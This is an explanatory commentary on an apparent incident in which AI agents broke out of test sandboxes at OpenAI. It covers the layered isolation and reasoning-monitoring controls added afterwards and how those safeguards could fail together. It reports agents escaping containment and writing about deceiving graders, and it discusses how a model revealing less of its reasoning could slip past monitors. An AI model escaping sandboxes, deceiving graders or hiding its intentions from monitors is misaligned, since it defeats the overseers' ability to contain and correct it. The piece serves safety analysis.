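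*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on a personal website, reports that OpenAI described other incidents that summer, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face incident. Separate incidents can still share a cause. If several developers hired the same contractor to build their test environments, a mistake in its standard set-up could affect all of them, much as one maintenance contractor can leave two kinds of level sensor out of order. OpenAI's description does not show whether the incidents shared a cause. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the configurations and identify who prepared them.

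### New layers and what they still share

OpenAI has since changed the arrangement that allowed one service to undermine several barriers. High-risk tests now have two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. The company is restricting or replacing the services that agents can reach and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. It aims to ensure that no single sandbox, control or service can let an agent escape if it fails.

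It also requires monitoring agents' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule deals with the delay in June, when people investigated an alert but let the test continue.

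The new layers may still share failure modes. OpenAI is testing its defences with its own models, which may miss the same weaknesses that a later model from the same family would miss, or may find exactly the ones it would exploit. The monitor depends on agents writing down what they intend. In July they wrote very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the graders, but McDermid and colleagues, discussing an earlier OpenAI model, noted that it was unclear how accurately such written reasoning reflects what a model is doing. If a future model reveals less, the monitor could miss its plans, and its actions might also be harder for the automatic reviewer to interpret.

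OpenAI could measure part of this overlap from records it already has. If the monitor and the reviewer each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25 per cent of those actions. If the measured joint miss rate is instead near 5 per cent, the second safeguard adds almost nothing to the first.
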